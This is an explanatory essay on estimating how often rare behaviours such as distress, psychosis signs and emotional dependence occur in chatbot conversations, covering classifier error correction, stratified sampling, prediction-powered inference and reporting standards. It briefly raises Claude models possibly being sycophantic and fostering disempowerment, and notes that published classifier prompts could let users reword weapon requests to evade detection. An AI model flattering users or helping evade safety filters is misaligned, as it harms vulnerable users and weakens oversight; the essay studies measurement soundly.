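Researchers can learn much more from the same amount of reading if they choose which messages to read. The easiest improvement is to check the flagged messages. In the example of a million messages, a reviewer could read all 1,090 flagged ones in about 18 hours and find the 90 true cases. The estimate would fall from 0.109% to 0.009%, close to the true 0.01%.

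The cases that the classifier missed are among the 998,910 unflagged messages. If the reviewer reads 5,000 of those at random and finds no cases, there could still be up to about 600 missed cases. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.009% to almost 0.07%. For very rare behaviour, checking the flagged messages takes little work and gives a trustworthy minimum, but a maximum is much harder to establish.

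Stratified sampling helps researchers find missed cases. They divide the unflagged items into groups, or strata, and read more from those where missed cases are likely. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 conversations. Another 5,000 are unflagged near misses, perhaps because the classifier was unsure or because they mention self-harm. The researchers have time to label 2,000 conversations.

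| Group | Conversations | Labelled | True cases found | Each label stands for | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 335 | 10 | 3,350 |
| Near misses | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 386 | | 3,940 |

The estimate is 3.9%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. A simple random sample would need around 16,000 labels to be as precise.

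Without the column of weights, the researchers would wrongly report the share of true cases as 19%, or 386 of 2,000 conversations. Statisticians call this weighting a design-based correction because it relies only on how the researchers chose the sample. An item with a 1 in 90 chance of selection stands for 90 items, however good or bad the classifier is. A poor classifier would widen the margin of error, but it wouldn't bias the estimate.

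Dobi and colleagues use the same principle at Pinterest every day. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and riskier items have a higher chance of selection, but they never use the score as the label. For the same number of labels, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations. In a simulation, moderate weighting by risk score made the margin of error 46% narrower than ignoring the scores, but very strong weighting made it almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did. Very strong weighting widens the margin because an item that had almost no chance of selection counts for an enormous number of others if it turns out to be a violation.

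The table has the same problem. Finding one case among 1,000 labels is compatible with a true rate of more than five per thousand, which would mean about 500 missed cases in the largest group instead of 90. The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable for such small counts, so the true figure could exceed 3.9% by somewhat more than the 0.3-point margin.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several ways of choosing which items to label in a set of 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.15%) were fraudulent. With about 3,600 labels, three methods that concentrated on transactions the model was unsure about produced "95%" intervals that contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for plain random sampling.

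Wu and colleagues suspect that the methods failed because of frauds the model had scored as very unlikely. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the methods seldom selected them. A sample without any of these frauds produced an estimate that was too low and a margin of error that was too narrow. All three methods failed even though they were set to spread half of their selection probability evenly over the transactions. The equivalent in chatbot data might be a user who sounds calm and practical while planning suicide. A list of near misses will leave that person out if it comes from the same classifier that missed them, so it should also draw on another source, such as a different model or reports from users.

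### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers who have already labelled a plain random sample can still use the classifier to improve their estimate. The method is called prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. It takes the classifier's answer for everything, measures how far off the classifier was on the items that people labelled, and subtracts the difference:

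estimate = share flagged overall − (share flagged in the labelled sample − share of true cases in the labelled sample)

In a hypothetical check, people label 2,000 conversations chosen at random from the same 100,000, of which the classifier flags 5%. By chance, the sample contains 110 flagged conversations instead of the expected 100. The reviewers find that 74 of the 110 are true cases and 36 are false alarms. They also find 12 cases that the classifier missed.

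Counting only the human labels gives 86 of 2,000, or 4.3%. Prediction-powered inference instead corrects the classifier's 5% rate for the whole set. In the human-labeled sample, the classifier's 36 false alarms outnumber its 12 misses by 24, so it overstates the rate by 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting that from 5% gives 3.8%, which is closer to the true 3.94%. The human-only estimate was too high because the sample happened to contain too many flagged conversations, as the classifier's results for the whole set show.

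A refined version, PPI++, adjusts only partly towards the classifier, depending on how informative it is. In this example it would make about 65% of the adjustment and arrive at 4.0%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formulas give these margins of error for the example, with the stratified design added for comparison:

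| How researchers use the 2,000 labels | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the classifier | ±0.85 |
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen | ±0.78 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | ±0.67 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | ±0.58 |
| Stratified sample | ±0.30 |

The method reduces labelling less when most flags are false. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that it reduces the number of labels needed by about *R*², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. For rare behaviour, *R*² is roughly sensitivity multiplied by positive predictive value. This product is about 55% in the example here, but only 7% for the classifier used to screen a million messages for signs of psychosis.

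For that second classifier, the basic version would make the margin of error about three times as wide as it would be without the classifier, because it would add the variation from a thousand false alarms to an estimate of a hundred cases. PPI++ avoids this by giving the classifier very little weight. The large savings in human labels reported in the literature often come from easier problems. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), for instance, reached a target precision with 616 human labels when the best rival method needed 742, but it was estimating the share of misinformation in a set of headlines where 55% were false.

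Prediction-powered inference in its basic form also requires the labelled items to come from the same population as the rest. In McBain and colleagues' sample of 370 conversations, the classifier flagged 12 more than the reviewers did, or 3.2% of the sample. Subtracting that from the classifier's 4.9% gives the 1.7% in the earlier table. This estimate is no more reliable than the others, because the sample had a different mix of conversations from the full collection. Feedback conversations like those in Anthropic's validation would not meet this requirement either. To use this method or the stratified one, a company has to let people read some ordinary conversations, which conflicts with the privacy that tools like Anthropic Insights exist to protect.

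### When reviewers disagree

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, even though people disagree about what counts as distress or risk. McBain and colleagues report that their two reviewers agreed on 94% of conversations, but most of the conversations were obviously unrelated to distress or risk and so were easy to agree on.

The study also reports a kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. This kappa and the 22 disagreements imply that both reviewers chose "mental health" for only about 24 conversations. They therefore disagreed about nearly half of the roughly 46 conversations that at least one of them considered related to mental health. Counting only the conversations both reviewers chose would give 6.5% of the sample, and counting all those either chose would give 12.4%. The third reviewer's decisions led to a figure of about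 10.5%, but another person might have settled the 22 disagreements differently.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations, they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If two clinicians make independent mistakes equally often, this level of agreement means that each is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether users were in crisis, so the study doesn't measure the error in the 0.01%, but it does suggest how often experts can disagree on a yes-or-no question in this field.

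When the behaviour is rare, human error can make the check useless. To show that a classifier's specificity is above 99.995%, reviewers would have to be at least that consistent. If they mislabelled one non-case in 1,000 through tiredness or a misclick, they would record 60 false cases among 60,000 messages, twice the 30 that a true rate of 0.05% would produce. Because there are so few positives, a second and third person can reread them all, which removes most of these errors. Cases the reviewers missed are harder to correct, because finding them would mean rereading every message.

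Reviewers should also work without seeing the classifier's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form showed the model's answer, which would have made people more likely to agree with it. The classifier would then look more accurate than it is, and any correction to the count would be too small.

Some disagreement arises because the cases are borderline. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts review Pinterest's false alarms, they usually find borderline material and seldom anything harmless. Many chatbot conversations are probably borderline too, like those whose severity ratings were one level off. A message from someone who is "so done with everything" may not meet a definition of suicidal intent, but a company might still want to count such messages. More labels won't settle a case like that, because the definition doesn't determine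 whether it counts.

### Why the published margins are too narrow

McBain and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.84% to 4.95% for their expansive definition, and state that it reflects sampling uncertainty, which is tiny with 620,699 conversations. The interval does not include error in the classifier's estimated specificity of 95%, which could easily be off by more than 2 points because the validation sample had only about 331 non-cases.

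Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes both kinds of error. Leaving out its small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of conversations the classifier labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of non-cases and cases that people labelled. With McBain and colleagues' figures, the margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, roughly 50 times the published one. Nearly all of it comes from *m*₀. Running the classifier on another million conversations would make almost no difference, while labelling another thousand non-cases would cut the margin in half.

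Lee and colleagues simulated a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Intervals based on the raw flags almost never contained the true rate, while intervals that accounted for the validation error contained it about 95% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gets the same kind of interval by redrawing both the main sample and the validation results 10,000 times, applying the correction each time, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of the corrected rates.

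Even these wider intervals assume that the classifier's error rates are the same for every kind of conversation and that the human labels are correct. They also take the definition, question wording and choice of model as fixed. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment on tweets, accounting for task design and model choice made the margin for hate speech about ten times as wide. Dobi and colleagues saw a similar effect in daily use at Pinterest, where for many policies the day-to-day movement in the figures comes less from sampling error than from how the model classifies ambiguous cases and from changes in what people post. Labelling a larger sample doesn't make the figure more trustworthy when the problem is how ambiguous cases are classified.

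## Comparing figures between companies and over time

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were affective, and said that this "aligns with findings from previous research by OpenAI". A reader can check a claim like this in four steps:

1. Write out both figures in full, with the population, unit of count, category boundary, severity threshold, classifier and period.
2. Remove every difference that the published numbers allow. This might mean picking the same severity level in both studies, or subtracting a category that only one of them counts.
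3. For each difference that remains, decide which figure it raises and estimate by how much.
4. Compare those effects with the gap between the figures. If they all raise the higher figure, they may explain the gap. If they all raise the lower one, the real gap is probably wider than the published one. If they work in both directions, or nobody can tell which way they work, the figures don't support a ranking unless the gap is far larger than the differences could produce.

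Some differences are too large to ignore when comparing figures, while others hardly matter. Moving a boundary changed one WildChat figure by a factor of 23, and OpenAI's shares of users were three to seven times its shares of messages. The dates of Anthropic's sample, 6 to 18 April 2025, had a much smaller effect. Only three of the 13 days fell on a weekend, when people use Claude more for personal matters. Judging by Anthropic's 2026 figures for weekday and weekend use, the shortage of weekend days lowered the 2.9% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

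Figures that match need the same check as figures that differ, because several differences can cancel out.

### Did the 2.9% match OpenAI's research?

Later in the same post, Anthropic refers to research from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. This is almost certainly *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which came out that spring. OpenAI's larger study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, didn't appear until September.

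Phang and colleagues ran 25 LLM classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the model. The other 20 checked for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey". Each of these 20 ran only if a related broad classifier had returned a positive result.

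The paper's main results give a rate for each classifier but no overall share of affective conversations, so they include no figure comparable to the 2.9%. Adding the rates would not give an overall share, because several classifiers can flag the same conversation.

The studies also covered different populations. OpenAI's main analysis covered people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, some chosen at random and others because they had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. Claude's 2.9% comes from text. If OpenAI had found the same share in voice conversations, that would correspond to roughly 0.3% to 1% in text, and Claude's share would be several times as high as ChatGPT's.

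Anthropic's looser claim, that both studies found "low rates of affective engagement", is fair. Even among heavy users, most people triggered most classifiers rarely or never. But Phang and colleagues focus more on a small number of users who triggered some classifiers in over half of their conversations. Anthropic didn't analyse individual users, so its study can't show whether Claude has a similar group of users.

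### Claude's 2.9% and ChatGPT's 1.9%

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, gives a share that can be compared with Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the paper draws on 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. The HBS AI Institute describes a representative sample of about 1.1 million, which may refer to only part of the analysis.

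The researchers had GPT-5 assign each message to exactly one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Labelling messages individually avoided forcing a single topic onto a long chat that changes subject. The researchers compared GPT-5's labels with human judgements of WildChat messages, which is useful evidence about accuracy, but its error rates could be different on ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

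UNU reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% involved games or role-play. The first topic is the closest match to Anthropic's affective category. Adding the second would give 2.3%, but that would include ordinary games. Leaving role-play out of Anthropic's figure makes little difference, because romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of Claude conversations.

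| | Claude (2.9%) | ChatGPT (1.9%) | Which figure the difference raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Free and Pro accounts, mostly used for work | Consumer accounts, mostly not used for work | ChatGPT's |
| Unit | Conversations | Messages | Unclear |
| Boundary | Six kinds of personal exchange, including coaching | One of 24 topics | Claude's |
| Threshold | No severity scale | No severity scale | Neither |
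| Classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 | GPT-5 | Unclear |
| Period | 6 to 18 April 2025 | About a year to mid-2025 | Unclear |

About 70% of ChatGPT use in the study was unrelated to work, while personal use on Claude averaged about 39% of conversations over a full week in 2026. Even so, ChatGPT's reported share of emotional conversations was lower than Claude's. Dividing each reported share by the share of non-work or personal use gives 2.7% of ChatGPT's non-work messages and 7.4% of Claude's personal conversations. The comparison is rough because the 39% comes from a year after Claude's 2.9% emotional share, and Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use.

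The category boundary has the opposite effect. Most of Claude's affective conversations were interpersonal advice or coaching, which could include planning a job search. OpenAI's scheme would probably put many of these under "how-to advice", or under a topic that combines health, fitness, beauty and self-care. Both belong to a larger group called practical guidance. Excluding tutoring, this group made up about 18% of ChatGPT messages. If one in 18 of those messages met Anthropic's definition of affective use, ChatGPT's figure would rise from 1.9% to 2.9%.

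Counting messages rather than conversations could have an equally large effect. If emotional conversations on ChatGPT were twice as long as average, 1.9% of messages would correspond to about 1% of conversations. If they were two-thirds as long, the share of conversations would be 2.9%.

So these figures don't show whether emotional use is more common on Claude or ChatGPT. They suggest it is a few per cent of use on each, but only under definitions like these. The AI Observatory's much wider category of health and relationships covered about 37% of its conversations.

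News reports changed some details that such a comparison depends on. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* gave the 1.9% as a share of conversations instead of messages. Euronews (2025) described the same messages as relating to "companionship or social-emotional issues", which makes a question about how to apologise to a colleague sound like a search for companionship.

In OpenAI's summary, 11% of use was also classed as "Expressing", which usually involved "personal reflection, exploration, and play". Someone looking for the share of personal reflection could therefore quote either 1.9% or 11% from the same study.

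### How the companies classify use

The companies designed their schemes for different purposes, so a conversation about loneliness can end up in very different places.

| Scheme | What receives a label | Categories | Where a conversation about loneliness would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, affective use (2025) | Conversation | Six kinds of personal exchange, which can overlap | Companionship or counselling |
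| Anthropic, Economic Index (2026) | Conversation | Work, personal or coursework, plus over 30 kinds of output | Personal |
| OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) | Message | 24 topics, plus asking, doing or expressing | Relationships and personal reflection |
| OpenAI, sensitive conversations (2025) | Message, and weekly user | Three kinds of risk | Nowhere, unless it shows signs of a risk |
| Microsoft, study of Copilot (2025) | Conversation | Work activities from O\*NET | No category of its own |

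Microsoft's scheme suits a study of jobs, but it can't be used to calculate the share of emotional use. Even companies that all use O\*NET might label the same conversation differently. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, point out that many O\*NET tasks combine several activities, which makes it hard to tell which part applies.

The same word can also mean different things in one company's reports. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance found that users asked for it in about 6% of conversations. Its June 2026 Economic Index report found that 11% of conversations produced "guidance" and that more than 80% of these, or about 9% of all conversations, were personal. Both samples included April 2026, so the higher figure is not evidence of growth. The Economic Index classified what Claude produced, while the earlier study classified what the user asked for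 and kept only one conversation per user.

### A rise in rated Claude conversations

Comparing a product with its own past removes some of these differences. Sharma and colleagues made this comparison for disempowerment potential, using 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for only a limited time.

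Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025. The amplifying factors, such as vulnerability and attachment, also rose. By November, about 5% of rated conversations had mild reality distortion potential, and about 4% showed moderate vulnerability.

The researchers used the same classifiers and prompts for every month, so a change in how they labelled conversations can't explain the rise. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because each full month had about 42,857 conversations, enough to measure a 5% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, although November had only 6,475.

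The paper warns, however, against comparing the levels in rated conversations with rates for ordinary traffic. The share of rated conversations with signs of actualized reality distortion reached about 1% in August 2025, around 20 times the 0.048% that the same study found in ordinary conversations that December. Much of this difference presumably comes from which conversations people choose to rate.

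Software development made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, while the six subject areas with the most disempowerment potential made up a growing share. This shift would raise the overall rate of disempowerment potential even if the rate within each subject stayed the same. But the rate within those six areas also rose, so the shift can't fully explain the increase.

This check doesn't follow the same people over time, and the mix of conversations *within* a subject could still have changed. If fewer conversations about relationships involved wedding speeches and more involved break-ups, the rate for that subject would rise even if Claude handled each kind as before.

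As Claude improved, fewer people may have had basic failures to complain about. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of those rated, which could raise the rate of disempowerment potential. Positive ratings did rise from 75.7% of the total in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. But if the rates of disempowerment potential among positive and negative ratings had each stayed the same, this shift could have caused a relative increase of at most 11% in the overall rate. Between May and August 2025, when the rate began to rise sharply, it could have added less than 3%. These figures don't rule out the possibility that the people giving positive ratings also changed.

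Vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that users' lives were steadily getting worse, but users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. If a man who had only asked for help with work emails mentioned that his wife had left him, the classifier would rate him as more vulnerable, even if he had been just as unhappy before.

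The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. If those models had simply been more sycophantic, the rate should have jumped when people started using them, but it climbed over several months. The new models could still have raised the rate gradually by attracting different users or encouraging people to talk about more personal things. Anthropic could test for a direct effect by having old and new models answer the same earlier messages and rating both sets of replies.

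Sharma and colleagues also found that mental health conversations tended to have more disempowerment potential in months when they were more common, with a correlation of 0.92. This might mean users prefer such conversations, but any two things that both rise over the same year will be strongly correlated, whatever the cause.

The rise among rated conversations therefore looks real, and it probably has more than one of these causes. The study doesn't show how much the rate rose in ordinary traffic, or how much of the rise was due to Claude's own behaviour.

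### When a new classifier doubles the rate

Sharma and colleagues could label the whole period at once, but a company that publishes figures regularly will probably want to replace its classifier eventually, which can create a break in the series. This is why OpenAI warned that its future figures might not be comparable with past ones. If it later reported signs of suicidal planning in 0.10% of weekly users instead of 0.15%, readers couldn't tell whether fewer people were at risk or OpenAI had changed how it counted them.

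Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are true cases of risky use, and a company switches to a classifier that catches more of them but also raises more false alarms.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 92% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| True cases flagged | 800 | 920 |
| Non-cases flagged | 198 | 1,089 |
| Reported rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rate doubles even though the conversations are the same. Only 120 of the 1,011 additional flags are true cases.

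If the company reported 1.0% for March using the old classifier and 2.1% for April using the new one, the problem would seem to have doubled in a month. The company can avoid this by running both classifiers for a few months and publishing both results. Readers would then see that the new classifier gave 2.0% for March, so the comparable increase was only 0.1 percentage points.

It might seem enough to double all the older figures, but the ratio between the two classifiers depends on how common the behaviour is. If the true rate a year earlier was 0.5%, the old classifier would have reported 0.6% and the new one would have reported about 1.55%. Doubling the old figure gives only 1.2%. It would also make the rise over the year look too large, because the new classifier would show an increase of about 30%, from 1.55% to 2.0%, while the doubled figures would show one of about 67%. (The true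 rate doubled, but false alarms hide part of the increase under either classifier.)

A better method is to run the new classifier on old conversations, but the company must have kept some of them, which conflicts with deleting private data promptly. One compromise is to keep a small monthly sample from users who agree to it. Running both classifiers on this sample would show how differently they label the same conversations, though it wouldn't establish the overall rate because volunteers may not represent all users.

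Changes in sampling can also make figures hard to compare over time. Earlier editions of Anthropic's Economic Index each used a seven-day sample, but the June 2026 edition sampled conversations continuously. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from that week would show a very different share of financial questions from one taken a month later. Anthropic could make the old and new editions easier to compare by also calculating figures from a single week of the new data.

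### Holding the mix of topics fixed

A rate can also change because people start using a product for different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that non-work messages grew from roughly half of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. If a risky behaviour occurred in a constant 1% of non-work messages and never in work messages, its share of all messages would have risen from about 0.5% to 0.73%.

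To separate the two effects, a company can record each topic's share of use in a base month. For every later month, it multiplies that month's rate within each topic by the topic's base-month share, then adds the results. In this example, the adjusted figure would stay at about 0.5%. The calculation works only if the company keeps the same topic definitions, or relabels the older conversations when it changes them.

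The adjusted figure shouldn't replace the ordinary one, because a change in the mix of topics can matter too. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use of ChatGPT came from changes within groups of people who had joined at the same time, not from newer users being more interested in personal use. Holding the mix fixed would hide this shift toward personal use among existing users. Publishing both figures would show how much of a rise came from the changing mix and how much from higher rates within topics.

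Even a consistent series may be too imprecise to show a trend in rare behaviour. OpenAI's Signals data covers July 2024 to September 2026, which makes it useful for following common topics. According to OpenAI's *Data dictionary* for the series, the figures come from 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy and rounds each share to three decimal places (the nearest 0.1%). A change from 1.9% to 2.0% between two months could easily be due to chance. A behaviour found in 0.01% of messages, like possible signs of psychosis or mania, would appear in about ten of the 100,000 messages, and its share would round to zero even if it became four times as common.

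## Reporting rules that make figures comparable and hard to game

Suppose that in one week, 10 million people have 100 million conversations with a company's chatbot, while other firms' software sends the same model another 100 million requests. A classifier finds signs of emotional dependence in 5 million of the conversations, which come from 1.5 million people, and rates 100,000 of them as severe. From the same data, the company could truthfully report that 0.05% of interactions show severe signs of dependence, and a campaign group could truthfully report that 15% of users show signs of dependence, a figure 300 times as large.

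Each choice behind those figures can be reasonable, and a publisher may make it without thinking about how the result will look. But companies usually benefit from a low figure, and critics and campaigners from a high one. The table lists seven choices that could raise or lower a figure without anyone saying anything false.

| Choice | Could lower the figure | Could raise the figure | Disclosure that would reveal it |
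|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Add API requests or work conversations | Keep only personal conversations | The starting total, and how many items each exclusion removed |
| Unit | Count messages | Count people over a long period | Shares of messages, conversations and weekly users |
| Definition | Require an explicit request for help | Count any mention of the topic | The full definition, with results under a narrower and a wider one |
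| Severity | Report only the top level | Include mild cases | The rate at every level |
| Classifier | Flag only obvious cases | Flag anything doubtful | The model, the prompt and the error rates against human labels |
| Period | Pick a working week | Pick a holiday | Dates fixed in advance, or a figure for every week |
| Categories published | Leave out an unwelcome one | Publish only the most alarming one | A list of everything the publisher measured |

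Meta's content moderation reports show how much the denominator can matter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongly removed content at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that about 8% or 9% of enforcement actions were mistakes. The two figures cover different periods, but the first is so much lower mainly because its denominator includes billions of posts that nobody would have considered removing.

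Survey researchers can similarly widen the unit they count. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a survey in which 42% of US teenagers said that *they or someone they knew* had had an AI companion in the past year. If one student in a class of 30 had a companion and the others knew about it, all 30 could answer "yes".

Publishing accurate error rates for a classifier makes it almost pointless to tune it to raise or lower the reported share. Suppose the true rate is 1%. A strict classifier with 50% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would report 0.6%, and a lenient one with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity would report 3.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for sensitivity and specificity, gives 1% in both cases.

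If a company publishes rates for three kinds of risk, readers can't tell whether it measured a fourth and withheld the rate because it disliked the result. A list of categories helps only if the company wrote it before it had any results and someone outside the company has a copy.

### A minimum report

Most of these disclosures would fit on two or three pages. A minimum report would contain:

1. The population and period, with the number of items that each exclusion removed.
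2. The unit of count, with results in a second unit where the data allow it.
3. The full definition, including how it treats borderline cases, and the exact prompt and model.
4. The number of cases at every level of severity.
5. How people checked the classifier, including how they chose the items, how often they agreed, and the counts behind the sensitivity and specificity.
6. The rate before and after correction for error, with a margin that covers both sampling and validation.
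7. Results under a narrow and a wide definition.
8. A version history, with the old and new methods applied to the same data whenever the method changes.

McBain and colleagues' study of WildChat, which produced the 23-fold gap between two definitions of mental health, would fill in much of this.

| Item | What the study provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 620,699 conversations from WildChat-4.8M | How many mental health conversations WildChat's publishers had already removed as toxic |
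| Unit | Conversations | A reliable share of people, since WildChat identifies users only by scrambled internet address |
| Definition | Two definitions and four scores | A score for whether the participant is a real person |
| Severity | A score for distress from 0 to 2 | A headline share that uses it |
| Validation | 370 conversations, 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity | The pool they came from, and a test of the narrow definition |
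| Correction | Uncorrected shares | A corrected share, which could be anywhere from zero to about 5% under the wide definition |
| Narrow and wide results | 0.21% and 4.90% | Nothing |
| Version history | Not needed for a single study | Nothing yet |

The missing correction is the most serious gap, because it leaves the size of the wide figure in doubt. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment would leave a different gap. It does well on severity, but one person checked its main ratings on only 50 conversations. McBain and colleagues themselves argue, in a passage that epocrates quotes, that "standardized reporting would help researchers, clinicians, and regulators benchmark chatbot performance".

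Meta's reports show why a version history matters. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to prohibited nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta attributes the increase to better training and new workflows for the people who label the samples. It also attributes an apparent rise in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) to improved measurement. To check such explanations, readers would need the new period's figure calculated with the old method.

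Meta's prevalence figures may soon become harder to compare over time. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the report for the first half of 2026, the nudity figure for Facebook fell from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08%. Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but if a language model also started labelling the samples in that period, some of the fall could come from the new labels.

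A fair objection to publishing the prompt is that it could help people evade detection. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could reword the request until a copy of the classifier no longer flagged it. The risk is smaller for classifiers that detect distress or attachment, since fewer of the people they flag are trying to get past a filter. A company can also use one classifier for statistics and a different, unpublished one for enforcement. Anthropic already accepts some of this exposure. When it assessed the privacy of the data it shares with researchers, it assumed that an attacker would know every part of the method, including prompts much like the real ones.

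Publishing every severity level could in principle reveal something about individuals. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm in itself, and I think few readers would, because nobody learns whose conversation it was.

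Cost is a bigger obstacle, especially for very rare behaviours, which require tens of thousands of human labels to measure. EU transparency rules for online services require more from larger companies and exempt most small firms from the basic reports. Rules for chatbots could similarly let a small company publish an uncorrected rate, as long as it labelled it as uncorrected.

A coding assistant and a companion app have little in common, so a single definition of dependence would suit neither. The eight items leave the definition to the publisher, but readers need some overlap between definitions to compare two companies. Each company could therefore report figures under its own definition and a shared one, perhaps based on the three tiers that McBain and colleagues propose.

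### Stronger checks

A company could complete all eight items and still have tried several methods before choosing one. To rule this out, it could register its definition, prompt, model and dates with an outside body before seeing any results. It could still test different wordings on a separate sample.

Registration can also lock in a mistake. Anthropic's outside partners had to settle their questions before they were run on Claude data, and one of the Oxford team's questions worked so badly that Anthropic removed the results. A publisher should be allowed to replace a bad question if it discloses the original and explains the change.

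Outsiders could also assemble a reference set of conversations, have clinicians label them, and ask every company to run its classifier on the set. Suppose company A reports suicidal planning in 0.05% of conversations and company B reports it in 0.15%. The reference set contains 200 true cases, of which A's classifier flags 100 and B's flags 190. If false alarms are negligible, the true rates are about 0.10% and 0.16%, so much of the threefold gap arose because A's classifier missed more cases.

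A company that trained its classifier on the test set's answers would score well without getting better at classifying real conversations. An outside body should therefore keep most of the test set secret, do the scoring and replace the conversations from time to time. Even then, the scores would give only a rough estimate of accuracy on ordinary traffic, because error rates change with the material. A few thousand conversations also couldn't confirm the 99.995% specificity that a reported share like 0.05% requires.

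A publisher could also report results under every reasonable combination of choices. Two category boundaries, three severity thresholds, two units and two classifiers give 24 figures. The publisher can reuse the same labels across thresholds and units, so it would need only four classifier runs, one for each pairing of boundary and classifier, and these would cost little.

Someone still has to decide which definitions are reasonable. A company could add several very narrow definitions to make a high figure look like an outlier, and a campaigner could do the reverse. It would be better for a company and its critics to agree on the list before either sees the results.

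### Anthropic's outside-access pilot

Outsiders need some access to a company's data to check whether it applied its method properly to real traffic. Anthropic believes its 2026 pilot was the first time outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already had relationships with all three. Each group chose its own research questions and designed its own study. Anthropic's staff helped adapt the questions to run on Anthropic Insights and reviewed them for legal and privacy problems. Anthropic says its staff didn't steer the studies towards flattering results.

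The agreements allowed Anthropic to review only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Anthropic still drew the samples, ran the tool, paid for the runs, read every cluster description before passing it on, and made the final decision about what to share. The partners then had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft. They reached their own conclusions, though Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its tool.

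| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, April–May 2026 | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | About 250,000 from Claude Code |
| Clusters redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in them | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

Anthropic told the partners why it had altered or removed each cluster. The 3.33% figure for Oxford excludes the question whose results Anthropic removed entirely. Anthropic discloses this in a footnote, but the exclusion shows how easily a percentage can omit a withheld category.

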